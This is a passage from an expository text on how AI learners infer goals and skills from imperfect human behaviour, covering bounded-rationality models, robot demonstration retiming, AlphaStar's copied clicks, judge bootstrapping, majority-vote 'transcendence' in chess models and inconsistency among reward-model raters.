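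The reward a learner can lose by ignoring what someone overlooked grows quickly with the length of the task. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on this loss proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is again how much the next step counts compared with the current one. That factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

### Plans that fail

Suppose the woman in the kitchen fills the dishwasher with plates, finds that her roasting tin no longer fits, and washes it in the sink. She does this because she didn't think far enough ahead, but a learner that assumes she planned the whole job will conclude that she wanted to wash the tin by hand, as she did the cup.

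*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces a planner that makes this kind of mistake. It explores a limited number of possible situations, guided by a rough estimate of how far each is from the goal. When it reaches the limit, which varies at random, it carries out the partial plan it has found and searches again.

To infer a goal, the program keeps many guesses at once, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every step the person takes, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit that step and extends their plans only as far as it needs to. The standard method has to work out what to do in every situation for every possible goal before it starts. In a maze puzzle, the new program averaged 0.86 seconds per observed step, while the standard method averaged 154 seconds.

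The puzzle has three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In the follow-up study *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people a player who wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. The player uses a key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second door. The 18 participants in the analysis recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though the red gem was now out of reach.

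Assuming a planner with limited foresight led the learner to the same conclusion. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational planner did not, because such a planner works out the consequences of every action in advance and errs only in choosing between actions. It would be unlikely to waste the key if its goal were the red gem, so the learner shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key.

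Alanqary and colleagues also allowed for clumsy actions and confusion about the goal. In a second task, a player stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and produced "paer" before correcting it to "pear". Once all the letters were in the stack, the 27 participants in that analysis concluded that the intended word was "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which would have taken fewer moves from that point.

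Across all the clips, the full model's conclusions correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem task and 0.86 in the block task. (In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' pilot with eight people, the correlations were 0.89 for limited foresight and 0.51 for the standard method.) But simpler models did slightly better on clumsy actions in both tasks. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted stacking that took only one or two moves to undo. Modelling foresight therefore matters most when a mistake has lasting consequences, as with the wasted key.

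People could often infer the goal even when they couldn't explain what had gone wrong. In the block task, they recognised clumsy actions as clumsy only 20% of the time. A household robot may not need a full explanation to help. Once it has worked out that the tin was meant for the dishwasher, it can rearrange the plates.

### How long someone thinks

In the Boltzmann formula, the probability of an action depends on what the action is worth, but not on how hard it is to work that out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who goes to an orange star instead of a blue one when both are easy to find. When finding the orange star takes a harder search, she goes to the blue one, although the route to the orange star is no longer than before. Someone who can think only a few moves ahead would behave this way,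 but a perfect planner would not, whatever fixed values the two stars had.

Jacob and colleagues therefore give each person an inference budget, b, which is the number of steps of thinking she does before she acts:

π(a | s) = Σ p(b) × π(a | s, R, b), with the sum over all possible budgets

Here p(b) is how often she thinks for b steps, and π(a | s, R, b) is the probability that she would then choose action a in situation s, given her reward function R. The learner estimates R and p(b) together. To keep this fast, Jacob and colleagues use search methods that can stop at any point and still give an answer. One long search then also gives the answers for every smaller b.

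They tried this on three tasks and measured how often the model predicted the next step in a maze, the colour a speaker meant, and the next move in a chess game.

| Task | Whose behaviour | Correct with inferred budgets | Correct with the main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
| Colour descriptions, players grouped by skill | People | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | People | 44.2% | 43.8% |

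The gain was large in the maze, where the simulated agents' planning matched the model, but it almost disappeared with human data. When the researchers grouped the colour descriptions by difficulty instead of skill, inferred budgets did slightly worse than the alternative (82.7% against 83.5%).

The inferred budgets were more informative. In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three patches so that a partner can pick it out, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the partner will understand the words. The weakest players seemed to name the colour literally. Stronger players sometimes considered the other patches, for example by calling a purple patch "blue" because another patch was a better match for "purple". In chess, the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available.

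These results are good evidence that budgets capture differences in skill, but weak evidence that budgets help a learner discover what people want. Chess can't test whether they do, because both players want to win.

### When a bias is the best use of thought

Thinking takes time and effort that a person could spend on something else. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that many apparent errors of judgement come from using these resources well. A resource-rational person uses the method of deciding, h, that gives the largest value of

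E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

where E stands for the expected value, u is how good the resulting decision is for her, and the choice of h includes only methods her brain can carry out. She doesn't do this calculation herself. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly done it for her, and only approximately.

To apply the idea, a researcher first states the problem that a mental ability solves. The researcher then lists the methods the mind might use and the time and effort each would take, and finds the one that best balances these against accuracy. Finally, the researcher compares that method's predictions with people's behaviour and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

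This can explain behaviours such as satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths describe someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. She takes the second one, which pays at least $5.50, without looking at the other five.

Suppose that each gamble is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10, and that she learns its worth by studying it. If the best one so far is worth t dollars, studying another improves on it by (10 − t)²/20 dollars on average. If studying a gamble takes time and effort worth $1.25 to her, she should stop as soon as she finds one worth at least $5. A machine that can study a gamble for one cent should keep looking until it finds one worth at least about $9.55, or has studied them all.

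As with the plates, the machine should keep what she values but account for its own time and effort instead of hers. Her $5 threshold reflects how long she takes to study a gamble, so the machine should not copy it. It also should not assume that she rejected the five gambles she never looked at.

Anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, may be another case. People's social security numbers had this effect in the chocolate example. According to *Pause before action*, Lieder and co-workers suggest that people start from the number and repeatedly consider small changes, which they are more likely to accept if the new value is more plausible. Someone who stops early stays too close to that number. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a related model in which anchoring appears mainly when people consider only a few possibilities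 before they stop. A learner that can make more adjustments has no reason to stop where people did. But this explanation may be wrong, because some studies of the standard anchoring task, cited in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, found no sign that people adjust at all.

Some departures from the ideal do not fit the theory. In experiments on simple visual judgements, people gathered more evidence than would have maximised their earnings per second. A researcher can also keep changing the assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes until the model produces almost any bias, which would make the theory hard to refute. These assumptions therefore need independent support, such as measurements of how long each mental step takes. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach as a method for building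 models of thought, not as a new standard for judging people.

### What mistakes can reveal

The earlier example of the optimist near a dangerous hole, from *Human irrationality*, showed that a known bias can reveal a preference that perfect planning would hide. To test how general this is, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people in the same paper with eight kinds of irrationality, including noisy choice, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. Each kind changed one part of the equation that defines a perfect planner. With enough behaviour to observe, seven of the eight revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did, provided that the irrationality had a suitable strength and the learner knew exactly what it was.

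In a driving simulation, a driver had to merge between two cars, and the learner had to work out which of four reward functions she was following. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, whatever their rewards. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the rest merged.

Chan and colleagues scored the learner by the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four possibilities scores log 4, or 1.386. After watching the far-sighted drivers, the learner scored 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. After watching the short-sighted ones, it scored 0.690, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.50 for the true reward function, up from 0.25 for guessing.

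Noisy choice helps for a different reason. If the woman in the kitchen never made a mistake, she would wash the cup by hand every evening whether she cared about it slightly or enormously. If she sometimes puts it in the dishwasher by mistake, but less often the more she cares about it, a learner can infer how much she cares from how often she does it.

The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues gave it the usual Boltzmann-rational planner for people who had some other irrationality, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't take the distant one into account, and the learner concludes that the distant one can't be worth much more. In many cases, though, a learner given the kind of irrationality but not its strength still did better than one that assumed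 Boltzmann rationality.

All of these people were simulated, because experimenters can't assign a real person a bias or look up their true reward function. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots get more information. That might help a robot that infers rewards and takes the demonstrators' training into account, but a robot trained by behaviour cloning would become short-sighted itself.

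### People who are still finding out what they want

All the models so far assume that the demonstrator already knows what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In one example, a user of a film service tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are partly experiments, so they are a poor guide to her taste.

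How much the service can infer depends on how she learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret per choice falls towards zero. Regret is the difference between how much she would have enjoyed the best choice every time and how much she enjoyed her actual choices. Under this assumption, the service can do almost as well as she does by offering whatever she chose last. If enjoyment is measured from 0 to 1 per film, the service's total regret exceeds hers by at most 1.

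But the service can't learn how much she likes anything else. Suppose she watches thrillers every time. She would have no regret whether she liked only thrillers or liked all genres equally, and her behaviour is identical in both cases. Whatever method the service uses, its estimate must be wrong in at least one of them, and seeing her choose more thrillers will never correct it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assume that she chooses Boltzmann-rationally from her current estimates of what she likes, and that these estimates approach the truth. The service can count how often she has chosen each genre and convert the proportions into values, using the earlier formula for the difference between two actions. Suppose she watches ten thrillers and ten comedies while finding out what she likes, and from then on chooses three thrillers for every comedy. With β at 1, thrillers are worth log 3,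 or 1.10, units more to her than comedies. After 40 films she will have seen 25 thrillers and 15 comedies, which gives an estimate of log(25/15), or 0.51. After 400 films the estimate is 1.03, because the early experiments are then only a small part of the record.

The general result is that if the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the service's total error doesn't either, apart from a slowly growing factor. With 100 times as many choices, the service's average error per choice therefore falls to roughly a tenth of what it was.

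These results are mathematical and involve no experiments on people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the second model still ignores bounded rationality, because it requires people eventually to estimate every value perfectly. The model also needs a long record of a person's behaviour. The woman in the kitchen may spend her first weeks in the sling trying different ways to carry things, and if the sling comes off before she has settled on one, the robot will have seen little except these attempts.

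## Robots that copy the slowness of the people who steer them

Many robot arms learn from people who steer them remotely, for example with hand controllers and a virtual-reality headset. These demonstrators are slow, even when they know exactly what to do. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators with over 100 hours of practice still struggle to steer a robot as fluently as they use their own hands. They cannot see the scene from every side, and they feel nothing when the gripper touches an object. The robot's arm and hand differ from theirs, and the equipment adds a delay, so they may have to wait for the video to catch up. Novices also often hesitate where experienced operators do not, according to *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, by Seungyong Moon and colleagues.

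Behaviour cloning copies the operator's pace along with the task because the recorded actions include both. In DROID, a large collection of remotely steered demonstrations, the gripper typically moves at 228 millimetres a second when it is not near a grasp. If a recording stores 15 arm positions a second, the gripper moves about 15 millimetres between one position and the next, and a policy that learns to predict the next position will move in steps of the same size. If the operator stops for half a second to check the view, seven or eight positions in a row are the same, and the policy learns to stay still.

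The simplest remedy is to play back the policy's actions faster. When Guo and colleagues doubled the speed in 11 simulated tasks, one type of policy's success rate fell from 77% to 69%. An arm that moves faster lags further behind its commands, so the robot ends up in situations that never occurred in training. Some parts of a task also need more time than others.

### Speeding up where demonstrators differ

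People vary more in how they reach across an empty table than in how they put a peg into a hole. Guo and colleagues treat agreement between demonstrators as a sign that precision matters, and let the robot speed up where demonstrators vary.

Their method first clones the slow demonstrations. At each recorded moment, it samples many actions from the cloned policy and measures how much they vary, using entropy:

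H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the estimated probability of action a. A policy that is equally likely to move in any of four directions has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If it gives one direction a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. A clustering algorithm then marks stretches of low entropy as precise and the rest as casual.

Next, the method drops some of the recorded positions, including a larger share of those in the casual stretches. The remaining positions are further apart, so a new policy trained on them moves faster. The method makes several shortened copies of each stretch, each starting from a different frame, so that every camera image still appears in training. Without the extra copies, average success on two tasks fell from 56% to 29% for the same type of policy.

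Those two tasks, passing a cube between two robot hands and inserting a peg, also show why it matters where the robot speeds up.

| Training recordings | Cube: success | Cube: steps taken | Peg: success | Peg: steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 72% | 291 | 21% | 452 |
| Twice as fast throughout | 80% | 167 | 27% | 242 |
| Three times as fast throughout | 47% | 126 | 7% | 163 |
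| Faster where demonstrators vary | 81% | 121 | 30% | 151 |

The entropy method was slightly quicker than tripling the speed throughout, and it succeeded far more often. Even doubling the speed throughout helped when the policy trained at that speed. Guo and colleagues suggest that a shorter task gives the policy fewer decisions over which small errors can build up.

On a real two-armed robot, the time to sort bottles fell from 57 seconds to 20, and successes rose from 29 in 40 trials to 31. When the robot had to scan bags on a conveyor belt running at twice its usual speed, successes rose from 2 in 30 to 16 in 30. A few results were slightly worse. With another type of policy, successes on the belt at its usual speed fell from 28 in 30 to 25 in 30, although the robot took half as long.

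Operators' agreement doesn't always mean that a step needs precision, though. If a delayed video makes every operator wait at the same point, the method may preserve the wait. It could also speed up a task that needs care if people do it in different ways. For example, people might carry full cups of coffee across a kitchen slowly but by many different routes. A designer also has to choose by hand how much faster the robot should go.

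### Changing speed during the task

*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the demonstrations at their original pace and speeds up the robot when it acts. The policy plans a short sequence of movements at a time, and at high speed one plan may not follow smoothly from the last. The system therefore guides each new plan towards the unfinished part of the previous one, unless the arm has strayed too far for that part to be useful.

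The policy also learns to predict the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations instead of those the operator commanded. The arm lagged behind the commands by an amount that depended on its speed and controller, so the same commands would lead to different positions at another speed. A more precise controller then follows the predicted positions closely.

The robot slows down when the policy recognises a complicated movement, or when the gripper is about to open or close. Otherwise it speeds up. The time it spends on each step is

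δ = max(c × δ₀, δ_min)

where δ₀ is the time between steps in the demonstration and c is the fraction of that time the designer wants to use. The minimum, δ_min, keeps the robot from running out of planned movements before the computer has finished the next plan. Suppose δ₀ is 100 milliseconds and δ_min is 30. A designer who asks for a fivefold speed-up sets c to 0.2, which would give 20 milliseconds, but the robot will take 30 and so go only 3.3 times as fast. While the computer works on the next plan, the robot carries on with the old one.

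The reported fourfold speed-up comes from a simulation in which the robot only had to lift an object. It did this 3.98 times as fast as the demonstrators and succeeded every time. On a task that needed more precision, fitting a square nut onto a peg, it was only 1.18 times as fast.

On real robots, the largest speed-up was 3.26 times, for wiping a board. But the robot succeeded in only 7 of 10 trials, while a policy that the researchers had simply sped up succeeded in 9. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that their controller could not adjust to continuous contact with the board. Their system did better than the simple speed-up at packing chicken (9 successes to 4) and stacking cups (4 to 1). The comparison did not include the policy at its original speed, so it is unclear how many failures the extra speed caused. In simulation, the faster arm could also accidentally throw a can out of its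 working area.

### Taking the pace from people with better controls

Moon and colleagues compare the operators with people who had an easier way to do the task, which neither method above does. They use recordings of people moving a gripper with their own hands. These people don't work through a remote robot, so their pace shows how much of the operators' slowness comes from the controls.

Away from grasps, the handheld gripper typically moved at 274 millimetres a second, compared with 228 for the remotely steered one. Two to four centimetres from a grasp or release, the handheld gripper slowed to about 184 and the steered one to about 103. Both grippers slowed down, so the task itself probably causes some of the slowness near a grasp. The steering controls are a likely cause of the rest.

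To remove this slowness, the researchers first separate the path of a movement from its timing. They measure progress by how far the arm and gripper have moved, so pauses don't count. A neural network then learns to predict the demonstrator's speed over each two centimetres of path. Its inputs are the shape of the path, images from a wrist camera, the task instruction and a label for the type of recording.

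To retime a steered demonstration, they keep its path and predict how fast a person with the handheld gripper would have followed it. The new duration is

T = Σ Δ / v_j

where Δ is two centimetres and v_j is the predicted speed over stretch j. A stretch that took 0.20 seconds at 100 millimetres a second takes 0.13 seconds at 157.

The camera images complicate this step because they show whether a robot or a person is moving the gripper. The researchers therefore calculate the effect of changing the label without using the images, then add that effect to a prediction that does use them.

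The retimed movements were 1.57 times as fast close to a grasp and 1.28 times as fast away from one. DemoSpeedup does the opposite, speeding up movements through open space more than those that need precision. Its rule correctly identifies where precision matters, but the operators' controls may also have slowed them most in those places.

The controller uses the human pace as an upper limit and slows the robot wherever the robot's limits require it. The controller can matter more than the retiming. Even a policy trained on the original timing folded a towel in 29 of 30 trials with the new controller, compared with 4 of 30 with a standard one.

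Across 120 simulated tasks, the retimed policy succeeded 60.8% of the time at 2.4 times the original speed. A policy that the researchers had sped up evenly to about the same pace succeeded 53.0% of the time. (At the original speed the figure was only 46.2%, partly because each task had a time limit.)

The best-known result compares faster and slower demonstrations of cup stacking, all made with the same handheld gripper. The researchers retimed all 412 demonstrations to the pace of the shortest quarter. Trained on the retimed demonstrations, the robot stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, as often as before. A policy trained only on the shortest quarter succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, and its successful attempts took 7.14 seconds. The slower demonstrations were evidently still useful for learning how to move, even though their timing was a poor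 guide.

The general method, like the one Qadri and colleagues proposed for danger zones, is to compare demonstrators with different abilities and keep what they share. Here the designer also takes the timing from the less constrained demonstrators, and the robot then applies its own limits. As with watching the woman with and without her sling, this works only if the people being compared want the same thing. The quickest demonstrators in the cup experiment might have been more skilled, or they might have cared less about knocking a cup over.

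Moon and colleagues also acknowledge that their model can only transfer a pace that at least one demonstrator has shown, so it will keep any slowness that all the demonstrators share.

### When slowness was care

If a woman washes her painted cup slowly to protect the rim, a robot that copies a hurried guest's pace would disregard something she values. Even a robot that knows she wants the rim protected may need the extra time to protect it.

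Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, tested how success changes with speed. A simulated humanoid had to pick up a small parcel, turn it and insert it into a receptacle with a centimetre to spare on each side. A program demonstrated the task 300 times, varying the speed after the grasp from half to twice normal. The learner trained on the 297 successful demonstrations. The program and the learner then each attempted the task 100 times at every speed.

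| Speed | Demonstrator's successes | Learner's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 times normal | 99 | 91 |
| Twice normal | 84 | 53 |

The learner's performance therefore dropped much more than the demonstrator's at double speed, even though it had trained on demonstrations at every speed in the table. Of its 47 failures, 35 were misaligned insertions and 10 were jams. It also did 16 percentage points worse than the demonstrator at half speed, so slowing down is not automatically safer.

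The arm's joints typically peaked at only about 11% of their maximum speed, so a controller that checked only joint speeds would not have slowed the arm down. More training data did not help much at double speed. With 50, 100 and 297 demonstrations, success at normal speed was 27%, 44% and 100%, but at double speed it was 46%, 44% and 53%.

Enwerem and colleagues also let each policy grasp the parcel and then moved the hand as the demonstrator would have. At double speed, this succeeded 95 times after the demonstrator's grasps and 64 times after the learner's. The learner never dropped a parcel on the way to the receptacle, so small differences in its grip may have mattered later, but the experiment could not separate these from what happened on contact.

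The demonstrator was a program, so the study cannot show why people are slow. It also covers only one simulated task. Two more copies of the learner, identical except for their random starting values, succeeded only 70% and 62% of the time at normal speed. But the study shows that a robot can perform perfectly at one speed and badly at another. Designers who retime demonstrations should test each stage of the task at the new speed, especially stages where objects touch.

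### Bodies that do not match

Retiming keeps the demonstrator's path, which helps only if the robot can follow it. When the robot's body is too different from the demonstrator's, the designer faces the correspondence problem, which Gergely distinguished from the question of what to imitate. The robot hand in *PatternDex* (2026) is large and has four fingers, so it cannot carry out movements copied finger by finger from a smaller human hand. Copying only the wrist position can also fail, because a hand of a different size may not reach the object. The researchers instead start from how the object should move and work out wrist movements and contact points that suit the robot.

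*Ego2Sim2Humanoid* (2026) describes a similar problem with a humanoid whose height, reach and hands differ from the demonstrator's. Its method searches for a collision-free movement that follows the person's head and brings the robot's hands to suitable places. The robot has to follow the recording in order but can change the timing.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, give a general version of the problem. Suppose the demonstrator goes through situations y₁, y₂ and so on by taking actions t₁, t₂ and so on. The learner looks for its own actions s₁, s₂ and so on, leading to situations x₁, x₂ and so on, that make the total mismatch as small as possible:

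Σ d((y_i, t_i), (x_i, s_i))

The function d measures how much the two differ at each step. If d compares only actions, the robot in the kitchen carries one plate at a time, but if it compares only the final situation, with the plates in the kitchen, the robot can carry stacks. Whoever chooses d is therefore judging which features of the behaviour are worth copying.

A learner can match its movements to a person's even when their bodies are very different. Dolphins that imitated people, for example, raised their tails out of the water when the person raised her legs. For robots, *Hand2Robot* (2026) divides the problem of copying people into matching actions, converting video from the person's viewpoint into data the robot can use, and allowing for different robot bodies.

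In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out that the same command to move a hand can have different physical effects when two robots carry it out, for instance because their grippers touch the object differently. They examined 21 systems or groups of methods for sharing skills between robots and identified the main work remaining before each could run on a new robot. Safe stopping and recovery was not the main work remaining for any of them. They take this to mean that the field has not yet made safe stopping and recovery a central research aim, not that it has solved the problem.

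### AlphaStar's useless clicks

Software can also copy habits that people develop when using controls. AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies in real time with a mouse and keyboard. It first learned by behaviour cloning from 971,000 recorded human games. After its first public matches in January 2019, Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said that it often repeated pointless move commands, which he attributed to imitation. Human players may repeat commands out of habit or to make sure that a command has registered.

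AlphaStar then trained by playing against versions of itself, with a reward for winning. This might have removed the useless clicks, but the training also penalised it for departing from the cloned policy. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that the penalty kept it trying a wide range of human strategies. In a simplified test, adding the penalty raised its rating from 1,020 to 1,400 on a scale like the one used in chess. Human habits also seem to have kept it from using some of its abilities. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly, but it didn't seem to take advantage of this.

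DeepMind capped how fast AlphaStar could act so that its games against people would be a fairer test. In the January matches, it could take up to 600 actions a minute over any five seconds and 300 over a full minute. Vinyals said these figures came from human statistics. But human totals include many useless clicks, and a program that makes fewer of them can do more under the same cap. A commenter on *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises a critic's theory that DeepMind had loosened the cap because copied clicks were using up the allowance. DeepMind does not appear to have confirmed this. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* adds that a fair comparison must also consider how accurately each side uses the mouse, what its actions are for and how it controls its view of the map.

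For later matches, DeepMind (2019) tightened the cap to 22 different actions in any five seconds, with help from the professional player Dario Wünsch. It also made AlphaStar view the game through a movable camera, as people do. AlphaStar averaged between 183 and 211 effective actions a minute, as counted by the game, depending on which of the three races it played. People averaged between 165 and 205, but their peaks were much higher than AlphaStar's.

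Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions with other limits. Halving the limit barely changed the program's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, but cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419. The rating also fell when they doubled the limit (to 1,411) or removed it (to 1,392). They suggest that the faster versions may have spent more of their training perfecting the control of individual units and less learning varied strategies.

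## Fatigue, slips and what averaging many people removes

Robots copy their operators' slowness because it is in nearly every recording. Many human errors are less regular. A learner that looks for what people usually do can leave out slips, which vary at random between people and occasions, but it will treat a systematic error as part of the task because people share and repeat it. If the woman in the kitchen absent-mindedly puts her painted cup in the dishwasher one evening in 100, a robot that always takes her most common action will wash it by hand every time, and so will look after the cup better than she does.

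### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, observed that a clinician "has his days". When bored, tired or distracted, he may judge the same case differently than before, and this random variation can only make him less accurate. To remove it, Goldberg fitted an equation to the clinician's judgements and used the equation in his place.

Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists, who had used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire to rate how psychotic each patient seemed. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each clinician, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best predicted that clinician's ratings from the scores. He used the diagnoses only to check the results.

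The typical clinician's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's at 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their clinicians.

The gain is small because the model loses something too. Its accuracy is G × Rₑ, and the clinician's is

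G × Rₑ × Rₛ + whatever the clinician knows that the weights miss

Rₑ is how well the best possible weights predict the diagnoses, G is how closely the clinician's weights agree with those, and Rₛ is how closely the clinician's ratings follow his own weights. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46 and Rₛ was 0.77. The model's accuracy is G times Rₑ, or 0.31. Multiplying by Rₛ lowers this to 0.24, and the clinician's extra knowledge raises it to 0.28. The model therefore gained about 0.07 by being consistent and lost about 0.04 by lacking the clinician's extra knowledge.

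Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of this average reached only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the slips. But a simple formula based on five of the scales reached 0.44, so the clinicians as a group were weighting the scores badly, and averaging could not correct that. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of their judgments will reproduce them.

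Later studies mostly agree with his result. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies containing 1,110 such models. The models were more accurate than the people in 42 of 52 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that expertise matters. The models showed no gain in four weather-forecasting tasks, as one would expect if the forecasters already applied their own rules consistently. In one study where people estimated IQ from inkblot tests, the models did clearly worse than the people, perhaps because the people used patterns that a weighted sum cannot express.

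### Taking the commonest choice

A learner that has observed many people can remove slips without fitting an equation to each of them. Suppose there are four things one could do with a greasy roasting tin, and only scrubbing it at once is right. If 40% of people scrub it and the rest split evenly over the three wrong actions, each wrong action gets 20%. A robot that copies a person at random is right 40% of the time. A robot that takes the commonest choice is always right, even though most people are wrong. (If it had watched only 100 people, it would still pick the right action about 99% of the time.)

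Now suppose it is late, and 55% of people leave the tin in the sink overnight because they are tired. The robot that copies a randomly chosen person does this 55% of the time, and the robot that takes the most common choice does it every time.

A shared error can be the most common choice even when most people don't make it. Suppose that a fraction t of people are tired and always take the shortcut, while everyone else chooses as in the first example, where the shortcut was one of the three wrong actions. The shortcut then makes up t + 0.2(1 − t) of the choices and scrubbing makes up 0.4(1 − t), so the shortcut is the most common choice when more than one person in six is tired.

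In many machine-learning systems, designers can choose behaviour anywhere between that of these two robots by setting a temperature, τ. The system raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. In the first example, the right action has a probability of 40% when τ is 1, 57% when τ is 0.5 and 99.7% when τ is 0.1.

### Chess models that outplay the people they learned from

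In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed the benefit with chess. They trained neural networks to predict the next character in written records of online games, without giving them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned from the games of players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a network nearly always plays its most likely move, the first two networks both reached a rating of about 1500. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

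The low temperature is essential. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a learner exactly reproduces a random mixture of experts, it cannot beat the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. A learner that takes the most likely action can beat them all if their errors are random or if each is good at a different part of the task.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Weak players may play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and if they blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. The network also chose a strong chess engine's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

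Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its players were too similar. In positions common enough to compare, mostly openings and endings, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among those rated up to 1500. They suggest that random mistakes explain the gap between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but not the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. If so, players rated up to 1500 share some limits that no vote among them can remove. Three networks are too few to establish this, though. None of them played clearly above 1500, so the limit may have been in the networks themselves, which were small and played without seeing the board.

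A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), also concludes that low temperatures help only when people's errors are uncorrelated. It describes two other ways for a learner to surpass its teachers. The learner can draw on specialists, if they mostly keep to their specialities, or it can combine facts that no single teacher had put together. The experiments were deliberately artificial, so they do not show how often either happens in ordinary training.

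The designers of Maia, a family of chess networks, wanted to keep human mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes how they trained separate networks on games by players in different rating bands from 1100 to 1900. Each network was best at predicting players of its own level. Even the network for 1900-rated players predicted 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players, as high a share as the strongest conventional engines predicted at any level. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced these with a single network that takes both players' ratings into account and predicts mistakes better.

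One purpose of this work is to build better teaching tools, and a chess tutor must predict a pupil's likely mistakes. The temperature matters again for a realistic practice opponent, because one that always played its most likely move would make only the mistakes that most players at that level make, and would leave out their slips.

### How consistent raters are

Developers of AI systems also average people's ratings when they train reward models, which can amplify a tendency that raters share. *PARIKSHA* (2024) found that human raters slightly favoured the longer of two answers, which may sometimes have been better. But if 55% of raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, training could produce a policy that nearly always writes the longer one, unless a penalty keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour, as in AlphaStar's training.

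Asking people to rate the same thing twice helps estimate how often they slip. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers to their own questions, then the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. This would happen if everyone had a fixed preference and departed from it 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At that rate, the majority of three independent ratings would match the person's real preference about 90% of the time. But some raters may have changed their minds, and others may have had no preference to begin with.

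Inconsistent ratings do not always cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person had rated an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, and the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

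Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these raters had no settled opinion, and that inattention cannot fully explain the pattern because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Inattention could still explain part of the 13-point gap. Someone who rates at random will average about 50, so if most requests deserve a higher rating, a careless rater will look permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether excluding inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

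### Too little time

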